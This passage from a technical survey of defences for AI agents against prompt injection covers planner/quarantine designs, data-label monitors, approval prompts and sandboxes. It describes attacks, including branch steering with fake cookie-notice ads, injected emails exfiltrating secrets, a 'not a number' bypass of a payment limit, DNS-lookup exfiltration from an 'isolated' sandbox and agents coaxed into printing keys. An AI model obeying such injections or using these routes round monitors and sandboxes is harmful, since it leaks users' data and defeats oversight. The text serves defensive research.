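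Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, account for nearly all of the 12.9%. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so these fixed attacks can't measure how much protection CaMeL adds to that model. Running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the overall average by another 3.2 points.

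### Tasks that require reading before deciding

The main objection to all these designs is that agents are useful because they can react to what they find. Costa and colleagues make the objection more precise by dividing tasks into two kinds. Let *D* be the set of possible states of the world and $[\![t]\!](d)$ the set of action sequences that complete task *t* in state *d*, leaving out queries to the model. The task is data-independent if

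$$\bigcap_{d \in D} [\![t]\!](d) \neq \varnothing$$

A task is data-independent if at least one sequence of tool calls and a final response completes it whatever the agent finds. The Project X request is data-independent if a stored summary counts as the same argument regardless of its contents. A request to complete today's items in a to-do app is data-dependent, because different lists require different calls.

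A fixed plan can still handle some data-dependent tasks. The earlier request to book a hotel only if its rating is above 4 is one example, because a program can include both outcomes in advance. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, therefore use three classes:

- Safe tasks need only a fixed program, with no language model reading the data.
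- Tasks that are "safe with influence" also need a quarantined model to interpret text, as in summarising reviews. An injection can change the answer but can't add an action.
- Replan-needed tasks take their instructions from the data, as when a user asks an agent to read incoming mail and complete every action item.

Piet and colleagues classified all 860 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated shops, forums and other websites. They rated 81% as "safe", 19% as "safe with influence" and none as "replan-needed".

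This evidence for fixed plans is weaker than it seems. Six people classified the tasks by hand without running an agent. They assumed that every website had a complete programming interface, but the existing interface of WebArena's forum supports only 33% of its tasks. Benchmark requests also tend to be better defined than real ones. Someone who tells a coding agent to fix an open issue wants it to act on a stranger's description, and the attack Microsoft found on a documentation project relied on that.

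In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose that when a plan can't cover what the agent finds, the agent should stop, explain the problem and wait for an updated request, so that new instructions come from the user. This protects the user only if they read the explanation carefully, because an injection that they copy into the new request becomes part of the plan.

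### Results on websites and computer screens

Chow and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Piet's, also built an agent of this kind, called Baya. It writes a Python program and tests it on simulated responses, without access to the live website. A separate process then runs the program on the site. The team manually prepared a programming interface for each of four WebArena sites, adding operations that the sites' own interfaces lacked, such as voting on a forum post.

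They compared Baya with two ordinary agents on 581 tasks, using three models, and ran a separate security test on two of the sites.

| | Baya | Ordinary agent with a browser and the prepared interface | Ordinary agent with a browser only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 77.8% | 66.7% | 55.1% |
| Attacks that influenced the agent | 0% | 16.2% | 25.5% |
| Average time per task | 327 seconds | 87 seconds | 60 seconds |
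| Average model cost per task | 70 cents | 34 cents | 16 cents |

Baya completed more tasks than the ordinary agents, although restrictions usually make an agent less useful. Chow and colleagues think Baya did better because models are good at writing code and the prepared interface offers clearer choices than a web page. Its lead over the better of the two ordinary agents was 22.9 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 2.4 with GPT-5.6 Luna. It sometimes did worse on the shopping sites, where a program needs several steps to build an order that a person can repeat by clicking "Reorder".

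The attack figures include cases in which an injection influenced an intermediate step but the attacker never reached the final goal. Attacks on the ordinary agents reached their final goal in only one of the 12 combinations of agent, model and site, where they did so 5.6% of the time. Baya also completed fewer legitimate tasks in parts of this test. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the forum, it completed 61.1%, compared with 91.7% and 100% for the ordinary agents.

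Baya's protection against added actions isn't specific to these attacks, but it depends on the prepared interface. If a program fails, the planner receives an error message and can revise the program up to three times. An interface that copied a customer's review into an error message would deliver untrusted text to the planner. Chow and colleagues forbid such messages and treat a violation as outside their threat model. They also exclude attacks that change the outcome of a planned action, such as a seller tricking the agent into buying a counterfeit.

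Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because the planner can't predict where a button will be or whether a pop-up will cover it. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a program with branches for what might appear on the screen. A quarantined model finds buttons and describes what is visible, and the program uses its answers to choose a branch. These programs averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and five calls for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo.

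The team tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in desktop applications. Of the 109 automatically scored tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed as an ordinary agent, the planned version completed 28% on the first attempt and 57% in at least one of five attempts. A user would benefit from the higher figure only if something could identify the successful attempt.

Foerster and colleagues also found an attack they call branch steering, which exploits the branches. Many plans include a step for dismissing cookie notices, so an attacker can buy an advertisement that looks like one. The agent clicks on it and opens the attacker's website. The team tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm each click, but some versions of the attack got past both checks. Rules like CaMeL's are difficult to apply here because the same click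 call can log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is under the pointer.

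## Checking each tool call: data labels, permissions and approval

Most tool calls contain more information to check than a click on a screen does. For example, a request to send an email includes a recipient and a body, and ordinary code can examine both before the harness acts. This code, called a runtime monitor, receives every call the model proposes and allows or denies it according to fixed rules. An injection can't change how the monitor applies these rules, even if it changes what the model proposes.

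A tool call often doesn't contain enough information to decide whether to allow it, because an email address looks the same whether it came from the employee or from a stranger's message. Data labels record where each value came from.

### Labels and how they combine

Costa and colleagues attach two labels to each piece of data, adapting an approach Dorothy Denning published in 1976. The integrity label is U (untrusted) if an outsider could have influenced the data and T (trusted) otherwise. The confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data.

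When software combines two pieces of data, the result gets the more restrictive label of each kind. It is untrusted if either piece was untrusted, and only people who may read both pieces may read it. In symbols, with $R_1$ and $R_2$ as the two sets of readers:

$$T \sqcup U = U \qquad\qquad R_1 \sqcup R_2 = R_1 \cap R_2$$

Nobody can reliably tell which words in a model's context influenced its output. The monitor therefore treats every word as an influence and gives each proposed call the combined label of the whole context. As the agent reads more, this label can only stay the same or become more restrictive.

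Costa and colleagues describe two rules that a monitor can apply to these labels. The trusted-action rule allows a consequential call only if both the choice of tool and the arguments are trusted. The permitted-flow rule allows a call to send data only to people who may already read it. It doesn't stop an injection from triggering an email, but it stops that email from giving anyone new access to the data.

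Suppose the office assistant's monitor allows an email that satisfies either rule. The employee can then deliberately share a file with someone new, while an email that a stranger may have influenced can go only to people who already have access. The employee asks for a summary of Project X for the manager, and the labels change as the assistant reads:

| Event | Labels on the new text | Labels on the whole context |
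|---|---|---|
| The employee makes the request | Trusted, anyone may read it | Trusted, anyone may read it |
| The document search returns the budget | Trusted, for the employee, manager and finance director | Trusted, for the employee, manager and finance director |
| The mail reader returns a stranger's email | Untrusted, for the employee and the stranger | Untrusted, for the employee only |
| The model proposes emailing the budget to the stranger | Same as the context | The monitor denies the call |

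The call breaks the trusted-action rule because the context is untrusted, and it breaks the permitted-flow rule because the stranger isn't allowed to read the budget. The monitor doesn't need to detect the injection, so rewording the email wouldn't help the attacker.

The monitor would also deny the email that the employee wanted. The context is just as untrusted when the model proposes writing to the manager, and the manager isn't allowed to read everything in it.

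### How FIDES hides text and reveals answers

FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, solves this problem by storing the stranger's email in a variable and showing the planner only the variable's name, as in the dual-LLM pattern. Unlike that pattern, FIDES hides a value only if reading it would make the label on the planner's context more restrictive. Each field can have its own label, so the planner might see an email's date but not its subject or body.

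As in the earlier dual-LLM example, a quarantined model writes the summary and the planner passes it to the email tool by name. The planner's context is still trusted, and so are the choice of tool and the recipient. A company can let the email go out by writing a rule that requires the tool choice and recipient to be trusted but allows untrusted text in the body.

Some tasks depend on what a variable contains. The planner can open the variable, but the planner's context then becomes untrusted and the monitor will deny many later calls. Alternatively, the planner can ask the quarantined model a question with a restricted set of answers. Suppose the user wants the agent to create a calendar event if any of three emails contains a meeting request. The planner asks the quarantined model whether one does, and FIDES forces the answer to be yes or no. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model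 extracts the details into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it.

An answer chosen from *n* options carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, which is too little to hold an instruction. FIDES records the type of answer in the label, so a company can decide that a one-bit answer is safe enough to allow before a consequential call. The attacker can still make the answer false and put an invented meeting in the calendar.

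FIDES also tracks only direct flows of data, so someone who sees which tools the agent calls may be able to infer a little about the secrets that influenced its choices. Costa and colleagues accepted this limitation because preventing such inferences would mean forbidding almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read something confidential.

### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, mainly with GPT-4o. They labelled a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, and chose the attack most effective against GPT-4o. Without a monitor, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. Hiding text in variables reduced the number to 21. Some injections still succeeded because the planner could open a variable and follow instructions it found there. When the monitor enforced its rules, no injection succeeded against either FIDES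 or the ordinary agent.

AgentDojo's scripts counted three successes against FIDES with the rules on. Costa and colleagues inspected the cases the scripts counted and rejected those in which the monitor had blocked the call, the rules permitted the action, or the injection had only changed some text. The zero therefore means that no injection broke the rules, though one could still have put a false sentence in a summary.

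Labels made the ordinary agent as secure as FIDES, so the advantage of FIDES is that it can complete more tasks. The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed when not under attack. The last row gives this share for data-dependent tasks, in which the right actions depend on what the agent reads.

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
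| Ordinary agent, with labels and rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| Data-dependent tasks | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |

The averages across the four areas are 84% with no rules, 42% for the ordinary agent with rules and 50% for FIDES. Security therefore lowers scores a lot, although a better model reduces the loss. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with rules grew from 8 points to 16, and its score on the travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%. FIDES had done badly on those tasks because GPT-4o handled variables clumsily, while the rules let the ordinary agent use most travel tools even after it had read untrusted text.

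A stronger model can't recover every lost task. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. A rule that prevents untrusted text from triggering payments must block these payments too. The version Costa and colleagues tested also lacked restricted answers, which might have let the agent complete some data-dependent tasks.

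All these results depend on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues could derive them from the benchmark's list of attacks, but a company has no such list, so it must work out which mailboxes, folders and fields outsiders can write to.

### Planning around the labels

In February 2026, an overlapping team argued that comparisons like the one above are unfair to monitors. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, point out that a deployed agent without labels usually asks a person before it does anything consequential. A benchmark score for an undefended agent leaves out the cost of those interruptions. They therefore count how often each agent needs approval, assuming that an agent with labels asks only when a call breaks a rule. If $v_i$ is the number of approvals in task *i* and there are *n* tasks, the completion rate with at most *k*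 approvals per task is

$$\mathrm{TCR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{\, i : \text{the agent completes task } i \text{ and } v_i \le k \,\}\bigr|$$

The agent Prudentia runs on top of FIDES and uses the same enforcement, but its planner is given the rules. Each tool description states whether the tool is consequential or sends data out, and the planner tracks the label of its own context. Before opening a variable, the planner must give a reason and list the calls likely to follow.

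Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text, which changes its label from untrusted to trusted. Suppose a harmless email lists ten tasks. Reading it would normally make the context untrusted, so the user would have to approve ten separate calls. If the user endorses the email, the agent can do all ten tasks after that one approval.

On AgentDojo with o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without any approvals, compared with 50.1% for FIDES, 35.5% for an ordinary agent with labels, and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential call. With o4-mini, Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% against 75.7%) but needed about half as many approvals (19.2 against 36.8 in total, averaged over five runs).

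Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark in which agents use simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. Attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. None diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. However, the user's task was always to post a comment or upvote a post, so the planner never had to open the untrusted text.

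The experiments assume that a person approves every legitimate request and stops every malicious one. This assumption matters more with endorsement, because if the user misses an injection in the email with ten items, the monitor will treat the injection as trusted and allow all the calls that follow from it.

### Fences and the first untrusted read

Confidentiality labels have to state in advance who may read what, which is awkward if the agent's job is to share information. PlanTERS instead uses the agent's plan as the standard. This November 2026 framework underlies Dongol's comparison of planning agents with reference versions that never obey outside text. Both versions run under the same monitor, and the agent is secure if an injection reveals only what the same plan could have revealed anyway.

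More precisely, an agent leaks a pair of possible secrets if an attacker can send it something that makes its visible calls differ depending on which secret is the real one. Let *Leaks* be the set of all such pairs. The agent is relatively secure if

$$\mathrm{Leaks}(\text{agent}) \subseteq \mathrm{Leaks}(\text{reference agent})$$

Suppose Alice lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker gains nothing by using an injection to get the calendar, since an ordinary meeting request would have produced it. But if the attacker uses an injection to get a password-reset code from the assistant's memory, the assistant is insecure, because the assistant's plan never sends that code to anyone.

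The definition can be too permissive. Suppose a plan tells any correspondent whether their guess at a secret number is right. An attacker could distinguish any two numbers by guessing one of them, so the definition still counts an injection that reveals the number outright as secure. Dongol also defines a stricter version that rejects this case.

The framework's most practical result concerns fences. A fence is a rule that takes tools away from the agent partway through a run. Dongol compares three plans that read an attacker's email and a secret but revoke the mail sender at different points:

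| Plan | Order of steps | What an injected call could send |
|---|---|---|
| Early fence | Revoke the mail sender, read the email, read the secret | Nothing |
| Middle fence | Read the email, revoke the mail sender, read the secret | Anything already in the agent's memory |
| Late fence | Read the email, read the secret, revoke the mail sender | The secret and anything in memory |

The only safe time to revoke the mail-sending tool is before the email enters the context, or as part of the same step. If the agent loses the tool after reading the email but before reading the secret, it can't use the tool to send that secret. But the model can obey an injection at any moment after reading it, and the agent may still hold data from an earlier session that it could send before losing the tool.

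Dongol proved a general version with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. If, at the first untrusted read, the monitor permanently revokes every tool that an injection could call, every plan is relatively secure. The proof covers every way the model might misread outside text, provided that each injection makes only one call and the secrets don't affect when the model obeys. An agent that handles one email after another can safely get its tools back only in a new session, because the old email would otherwise still be in the context.

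A fence makes an agent less useful, since an agent that loses its mail sender can't reply to the email it has just read. The security criterion doesn't measure this loss, so a monitor that denied every call would be perfectly secure by Dongol's definition.

PlanTERS covers only leaks, so an injection that deletes files or redirects a payment without revealing anything is outside its scope. It also excludes poisoned tool descriptions, systems of several agents, mistakes by the planner, and tools whose replies depend on the request, such as a search engine run by the attacker. It excludes ordinary agents whose model chooses every call because they have no fixed plan for the reference agent to follow. The main theorem also assumes that attackers can't see refusals. In one of Dongol's examples, an error message names the tool that the monitor refused, from which the attacker can learn how the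 user has set a private permission.

### Permission for a tool and permission for a call

A fence removes a tool completely, but an agent that handles refunds still needs its payment tool after reading a customer's message. Its monitor therefore has to decide whether a particular payment is acceptable.

In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of popular software for building agents: LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the agent toolkit from the payments company Stripe. In all of them, the developer chooses which tools the agent can use, but none checks by default whether the values in a particular call are authorised. LangChain commonly checks that the arguments have the right form, and LlamaIndex looks up the tool's name, before passing the model's values to the tool. Stripe's toolkit lets developers limit the types of action and the access key's permissions,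 but within those limits it forwards whatever amount, customer or payment reference the model supplies.

Developers can add their own checks or an approval step, so Mellafe Zuvic presents the gap as a design default and doesn't claim a vulnerability in any of the products. The audit also couldn't cover checks that Stripe may run on its own servers.

Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a prewritten tool call that stood in for a hijacked model's output. The call would change a simulated shop's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain's default code executed it. Mellafe Zuvic's monitor, ScopeGate, blocked the same call because the account wasn't on the shop's approved list.

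ScopeGate allows a call only if it passes four checks:

1. The operator's policy includes the tool.
2. Every restricted argument, such as an account or a web address, is on its approved list.
3. Any amount of money is a finite number between zero and a set limit.
4. If the policy requires one, the call comes with a key that prevents the same action from running twice.

It also denies the call if anything goes wrong during the checks. The third check is worded carefully because an early prototype tested only whether the amount exceeded the limit. Computers have a special value, "not a number", for which that comparison is always false, so a call containing it got through.

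The finished version of ScopeGate blocked all 48 calls in a test of disguised names, odd data types and similar tricks. Mellafe Zuvic then let a language model, GLM-5.2, attack it for 40 rounds and told the model why each call had failed. ScopeGate blocked all 29 of the model's unauthorised attempts. In a separate test, it allowed all ten harmless calls, though ten is too few to show how often it would block legitimate calls in real work.

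This kind of check is most useful with cheaper models. In a related test of 27 models, the 12 that Mellafe Zuvic classed as cost-optimised attempted unauthorised calls 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for the 15 flagship models. ScopeGate's decision doesn't depend on how susceptible the model is to injection.

The check depends on the list of approved accounts, which contained only one account in the payout test. A business that regularly pays new suppliers has to keep adding to the list. The list also can't stop a payment of the wrong amount to the right supplier if the amount is within the limit.

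### Admitting the outside text that a task needs

An agent may need a value that nobody could have listed in advance, such as a verification code emailed during a website login. ATrust and APEX, two defences from 2026, let some outside information influence the agent's actions so it can finish such tasks.

*ATrust* describes a trusted set that starts with only the user's request and grows as the agent works. After each tool call, a small language model splits the result into pieces and judges whether each one is relevant to the task, given what is already in the set. Only relevant pieces join the set and help the planner choose its next call. For example, a verification code is relevant if the agent has just requested one, but an instruction to forward the inbox usually isn't.

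ATrust's developers tested it on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks in which agents often have to follow legitimate instructions from outside sources. The table gives results for agents running on GPT-4o while under attack:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PIGuard, a detector | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| ATrust | 4.4% | 61.1% |

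CaMeL stopped every attack but completed none of the tasks, an extreme case of the problem with fixed plans. ATrust let a few attacks through but completed more tasks than the undefended agent.

ATrust lacks the guarantee that labels provide, because the small model that admits text can be deceived. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the attack success rate was 3.6% for the standard attacks, 8.3% when an automated method rewrote them, and 12.1% when the developers added a sentence vouching for the sources. The undefended agent's rate was 50.2%. The small model's special training mattered, since replacing that model with either of two general-purpose models raised the rate to 24% or 35%.

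Content can also be relevant but false. If the task is to pay a supplier, a forged notice of new bank details is highly relevant, and ATrust has no separate way to detect the forgery.

*APEX* takes a stricter approach, in which a language model turns the user's request into a contract before the agent reads anything untrusted. The contract lists the permitted actions and how each argument must be obtained. For Project X, it might permit one email to the manager, with a body based on the results of a mail search. The contract doesn't set the order of steps, so the agent has more freedom than under a fixed plan.

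When the agent proposes an action, APEX makes two checks. First, it tries to reconstruct every argument from the contract and a record of earlier tool results. If a proposed email has an extra recipient that the contract doesn't account for, APEX refuses to send it. For the second check, APEX replaces parts of the outside text that the task shouldn't need with random codes while the agent is working. If one of these codes appears in a proposed action, the model has used information it shouldn't need, and APEX blocks the action. It then tries to repair the action, or passes the remaining work to a fresh agent whose context doesn't contain the injection.

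APEX's developers tested it on six benchmarks with the DeepSeek-V4-Flash model. No attacks succeeded on five of them, and 0.56% succeeded on the sixth, which plants instructions in skill files. When there were no attacks, the agent completed 86.6% of AgentDojo's tasks with APEX and 88.7% without it. Three automated methods that adapt attacks to a defence never succeeded against APEX. On the same tests, they succeeded against the undefended agent 48% to 86% of the time.

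The two checks catch different attacks. On a benchmark that adds malicious tools, removing the first check raised the attack success rate from zero to 57.6%, while removing the second, the bait, made no difference. On a benchmark that poisons tool descriptions, removing the bait raised the rate to 6.5%.

APEX can't fully handle a request such as completing the to-do items in an email, because nobody can write the contract without knowing the items. It also relies on a model to write the contract correctly and to choose the right value when several fit. Its zero scores are therefore test results and don't provide the guarantees that follow from fixed rules and correct labels.

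The published figures don't show whether APEX is better than ATrust, because the tests used different models and setups. When there were no attacks, CaMeL completed 34% of AgentDojo tasks in ATrust's test with GPT-4o and 76% in APEX's test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

### Human approval

Most of these systems ask a person to decide on the calls they can't settle themselves, and that person needs to know exactly what they are approving. Dongol gives the example of an assistant that needs Alice's permission each time it sends an email. Alice approves a reply, and the monitor records that the assistant may use the mail sender once. Before sending the reply, the model follows an injected instruction and emails her private data to the attacker. The monitor allows this because the permission covers any email. The permission is now used up, so the assistant can't send the reply Alice approved.

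If Alice instead approves the exact recipient and text, the monitor blocks the injected email because it doesn't match what she approved. Dongol found only a tiny leak in this design. If the private data happens to match the approved reply exactly, the injected call goes through one step early, and an attacker who can time the assistant precisely could notice.

Approving exact calls is safer only if people read them, and there is good evidence that many don't. Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since most prompts are probably for safe commands.

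In a test with commands known to be dangerous, people stopped only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, according to Hyrax, a site that reported on Anthropic's data. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier stopped 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline during a session.

Anthropic used these results to justify letting the classifier replace most prompts by default, so it had an interest in the outcome, but the gap is very large. The classifier reviews commands better than a tired person does. It is still a model making a judgement, so it doesn't provide the certainty of a fixed rule, and an attacker can look for the 11% of commands that it misses.

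Too many prompts can also lead people to abandon approval altogether. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users tired of clicking could either set up a sandbox, which takes work, or turn off every prompt, which is easier but unsafe in most situations.

One remedy is to ask users less often, and about decisions they are more likely to consider. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than individual commands, although some may just want a different approach. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) moves the main approval to the start, turning the user's request into rules about commands, files and network addresses that the user confirms before any tool runs. The monitor then allows calls that match the permitted patterns, denies those that match forbidden ones, and asks the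 user only about the rest.

Text in web pages and emails can't influence the rules, because the user confirms them before the agent has read any of those sources. In tests with five models, ClawGuard raised the average share of attacks that failed from 62% to 90% on a benchmark of poisoned tools, and from 57% to 87% on one of poisoned skill files. Some attacks still succeeded, which shows that confirmed rules can still permit something harmful.

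Kolluri and colleagues suggest that approval prompts display the data's labels and origin, which an attacker can't alter. An employee asked to approve "send email" for the twentieth time that day will probably click yes, but may hesitate if the prompt shows that the recipient's address came from a stranger's message and that the attachment is the Project X budget.

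## Sandboxes: limits on files, network and credentials

A monitor can inspect a request to run a script, but it can't see what the script does after it starts. A script can launch other programs, and a routine command that installs a package can run code nobody has read. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (January 2026) therefore recommends enforcing limits in the operating system, where they apply to every process however it started.

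A sandbox enforces such limits. Its designers assume that the code inside may be hostile, so they don't need to recognise an injection. If *P* is the set of effects that the sandbox's policy permits, a working sandbox guarantees that

$$\text{for every program } c: \quad \mathrm{effects}(c) \subseteq P$$

The guarantee covers programs that an attacker wrote. It fails if a program can exploit a flaw in the software that enforces the limits, and it offers little protection if *P* includes something harmful.

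### What a sandbox shares with the host

Programs reach files, memory and the network through the kernel, the core of the operating system. Under process-level restriction, the code runs as an ordinary program on the host, and the kernel refuses certain requests. A container gives the code its own view of files, processes and the network, but still uses the host's kernel. A small virtual machine, or microVM, has its own kernel.

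| | Process-level restriction | Container | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | The host's | The host's | Its own |
| Files | The host's, within set limits | Its own, plus any shared folders | Its own, plus any shared folders |
| What an attacker gains from a kernel flaw | Possible control of the host | Possible control of the host | Control of the microVM, and a second flaw is needed to reach the host |
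| Approximate start-up time | 6–30 milliseconds | 300 milliseconds | 100 milliseconds |

The start-up times come from *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) and vary with the product and the machine. The paper's comparison also includes gVisor, which handles the code's requests in a separate program that acts as a kernel. gVisor takes about 200 milliseconds to start and can cause problems for some build tools. NVIDIA prefers it to sharing the host's kernel directly, but considers full virtualisation potentially stronger.

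A separate kernel doesn't stop data from leaving over the network. Red Hat (2026) showed this in July with three copies of a coding agent. One ran in a microVM with no network filter, and another in OpenShell, an NVIDIA sandbox that restricts processes and network destinations but shares the host's kernel. The third ran in OpenShell inside a microVM.

The first attack tried to send the agent's environment variables, which often contain keys, to an attacker's server. OpenShell blocked it, but the microVM on its own did not. The second attack exploited a kernel flaw that had been in Linux since 2017. With only OpenShell in place, it altered a file as seen by another container, but it failed inside the microVM. The combined sandbox stopped both attacks.

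Red Hat ran the attack commands directly, without asking a model to follow an injection. This is a sensible way to test a sandbox, which has to work after the model has failed. But Red Hat sells the microVM product, and for each product it chose one attack that the product was known not to cover. The test shows that the two protections differ, but gives little evidence of how often either fails.

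*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never test isolation designs and permission systems against each other on a shared benchmark. In tests on SandboxEscapeBench, one of the reviewed benchmarks, capable models could find and exploit known kinds of weakness in containers, so an attacker who hijacks an agent can use it to look for a way out of the sandbox.

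### Sandlock and the needs of agents

Cloud companies designed many of their sandboxes to run customers' services for hours or days. Wang and Zheng argue that agents' code is different in five ways:

- Agents run many short commands, sometimes dozens a minute, so a delay at each start adds up.
- The code often runs on a developer's own machine, and the developer may not have administrator rights to set up a sandbox.
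- Agents need the network to reach models, packages and documentation, so cutting it off completely is rarely practical.
- One task can combine steps that deserve different amounts of trust, such as reading a stranger's web page and opening a private file.
- The model decides what to run as it works, so nobody can write the ideal policy in advance.

Sandlock, a process-level sandbox for Linux, splits enforcement between the kernel and a small supervisor outside the sandbox. The kernel enforces rules known before a program starts, such as which folders it may read. The supervisor handles cases that depend on what happens later, such as the address the program tries to contact. If neither can decide safely, Sandlock refuses the request.

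The supervisor can also tighten the policy during a run. For example, an agent may need the network to install packages but not to run the tests that follow, so the harness can remove network access when the tests begin. Sandlock can also hold back file changes until the user reviews them and accepts or discards them.

On the team's Linux workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a simple command. Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run it. An agent that ran 40 such commands a minute would spend roughly 11 seconds of each minute on them with Docker and a quarter of a second with Sandlock. Keeping one container open would avoid most of Docker's delay, but later commands could then find files and secrets left by earlier ones.

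Sandlock had no measurable effect on the throughput of Redis, a database program, while Docker reduced it to about 76% of normal. Checking individual network messages increased the time for a short exchange between two sandboxed programs from 20 to 55 microseconds, but this hardly matters beside a model call that takes between a tenth of a second and ten seconds. MicroVMs' start-up time is also small next to most model calls, which weakens the case against using them.

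All ten of the team's checks on file, network and resource limits gave the expected result, but these were basic tests of whether the rules work, with no attacker trying to break them. Wang works for the company that develops Sandlock. The threat model assumes the host's kernel is secure, so it doesn't cover kernel flaws like the one in Red Hat's test. Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM for services that run hostile code from many customers.

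### Which step each control interrupts

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, treats three controls as mandatory: limits on network destinations, a ban on writing outside the workspace, and a ban on writing to configuration files anywhere. It also recommends keeping credentials out of the agent's reach. Each control blocks a different step of the attack after the model has obeyed an injection.

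| Control | Step it interrupts | What the attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Allow only approved network destinations | Sending data to the attacker or fetching new commands | Use an approved service or the agent's published output |
| Block writes outside the workspace | Planting a program or start-up setting that runs later with the user's privileges | Change the project's own code |
| Block writes to configuration files | Making an editor run commands, or adding instructions for later sessions | Put harmful code in a test or build script |
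| Keep credentials outside the sandbox | Copying a key and using it elsewhere | Use the key through whatever service holds it |

The third control addresses Pillar's finding that trusted programs outside a sandbox later ran files the agent had written. NVIDIA would forbid the agent to change these files even with the user's approval, so the user would have to edit them by hand. This is inconvenient when the task is to fix a project's settings, and the company still has to identify every file that counts as configuration.

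For files outside the workspace, NVIDIA suggests a company-wide list of sensitive locations that no user can override. Other blocked actions would need approval each time. If a user approved one harmless change to a start-up file and the product remembered the approval, an injection could later use that approval to make a harmful change.

Credentials need separate protection because a program that can read a key can use it as soon as it finds a way to communicate. NVIDIA recommends short-lived keys that cover only the current task. Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in microVMs, uses another method that keeps the key on the host. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the agent sends requests with a placeholder, and a proxy on the host that relays network traffic replaces the placeholder with the real key as each request leaves.

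This stops hijacked code from copying the key, but the code can still use it. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a similar problem with SSH, a system for logging in to other computers. The private keys stay on the host, but by default any process in the sandbox can have the host authenticate with them. The attacker loses this access when the sandbox closes, whereas a stolen key would work until someone revoked it.

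NVIDIA's July 2026 follow-up, *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, reports on six months of Red Team attacks on agents. Where companies had limited network access properly, the attackers had to do everything through the agent's chat, which made the attacks slower and less reliable. They still got secrets out by making a series of apparently legitimate requests that led agents to find keys in their own environments and print them in the chat.

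These attackers could talk to the agents directly, because many accepted anyone on the company's network. Someone who plants an injection in a web page usually can't see the agent's reply. The result still supports removing the keys, since a network filter can't protect a secret from someone who can read the agent's answers.

### AgentCore: name lookups in an isolated mode

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a cloud service for running agents, has a code interpreter that runs their Python in microVMs. Amazon Web Services (AWS) described the interpreter's Sandbox mode as completely isolated from outside networks, but the security company BeyondTrust (2026) reported in March that the mode still let code look up the addresses of websites.

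A DNS lookup can carry data even if the code can't open the website. The request contains the site's name and may reach a server controlled by the name's owner, so an attacker who owns the name can read data in the request and send data back in the reply. BeyondTrust used this channel to control code inside the sandbox and retrieve test files from Amazon's S3 storage service.

The interpreter's microVM kept the code from reaching the host. The loss depended on the permissions the customer had given the interpreter. A default role in AWS's starter kit could read every S3 file and stored secret in the customer's account. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, independently found the same gap. It warned that customers often give a sandboxed interpreter more privileges because they trust the isolation.

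Amazon replied that its services were "operating as expected". It said that Sandbox mode allowed lookups so that code could use S3. For complete isolation, it recommended another mode in which customers control lookups themselves. It also changed the documentation to describe "limited external network access".

The S3 explanation is plausible, and Unit 42 had suspected the same reason from its own tests, but code can reach S3 without being able to look up every domain name. AWS had also released a fix in November 2025, withdrawn it, and decided in December not to replace it. It closed the channel on April 15, 2026, a month after BeyondTrust published its findings.

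Docker Sandboxes had a similar gap. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), the list of approved destinations covered web traffic but not name lookups. Docker registered this as a vulnerability in June and gave it a medium severity score of 5.7.

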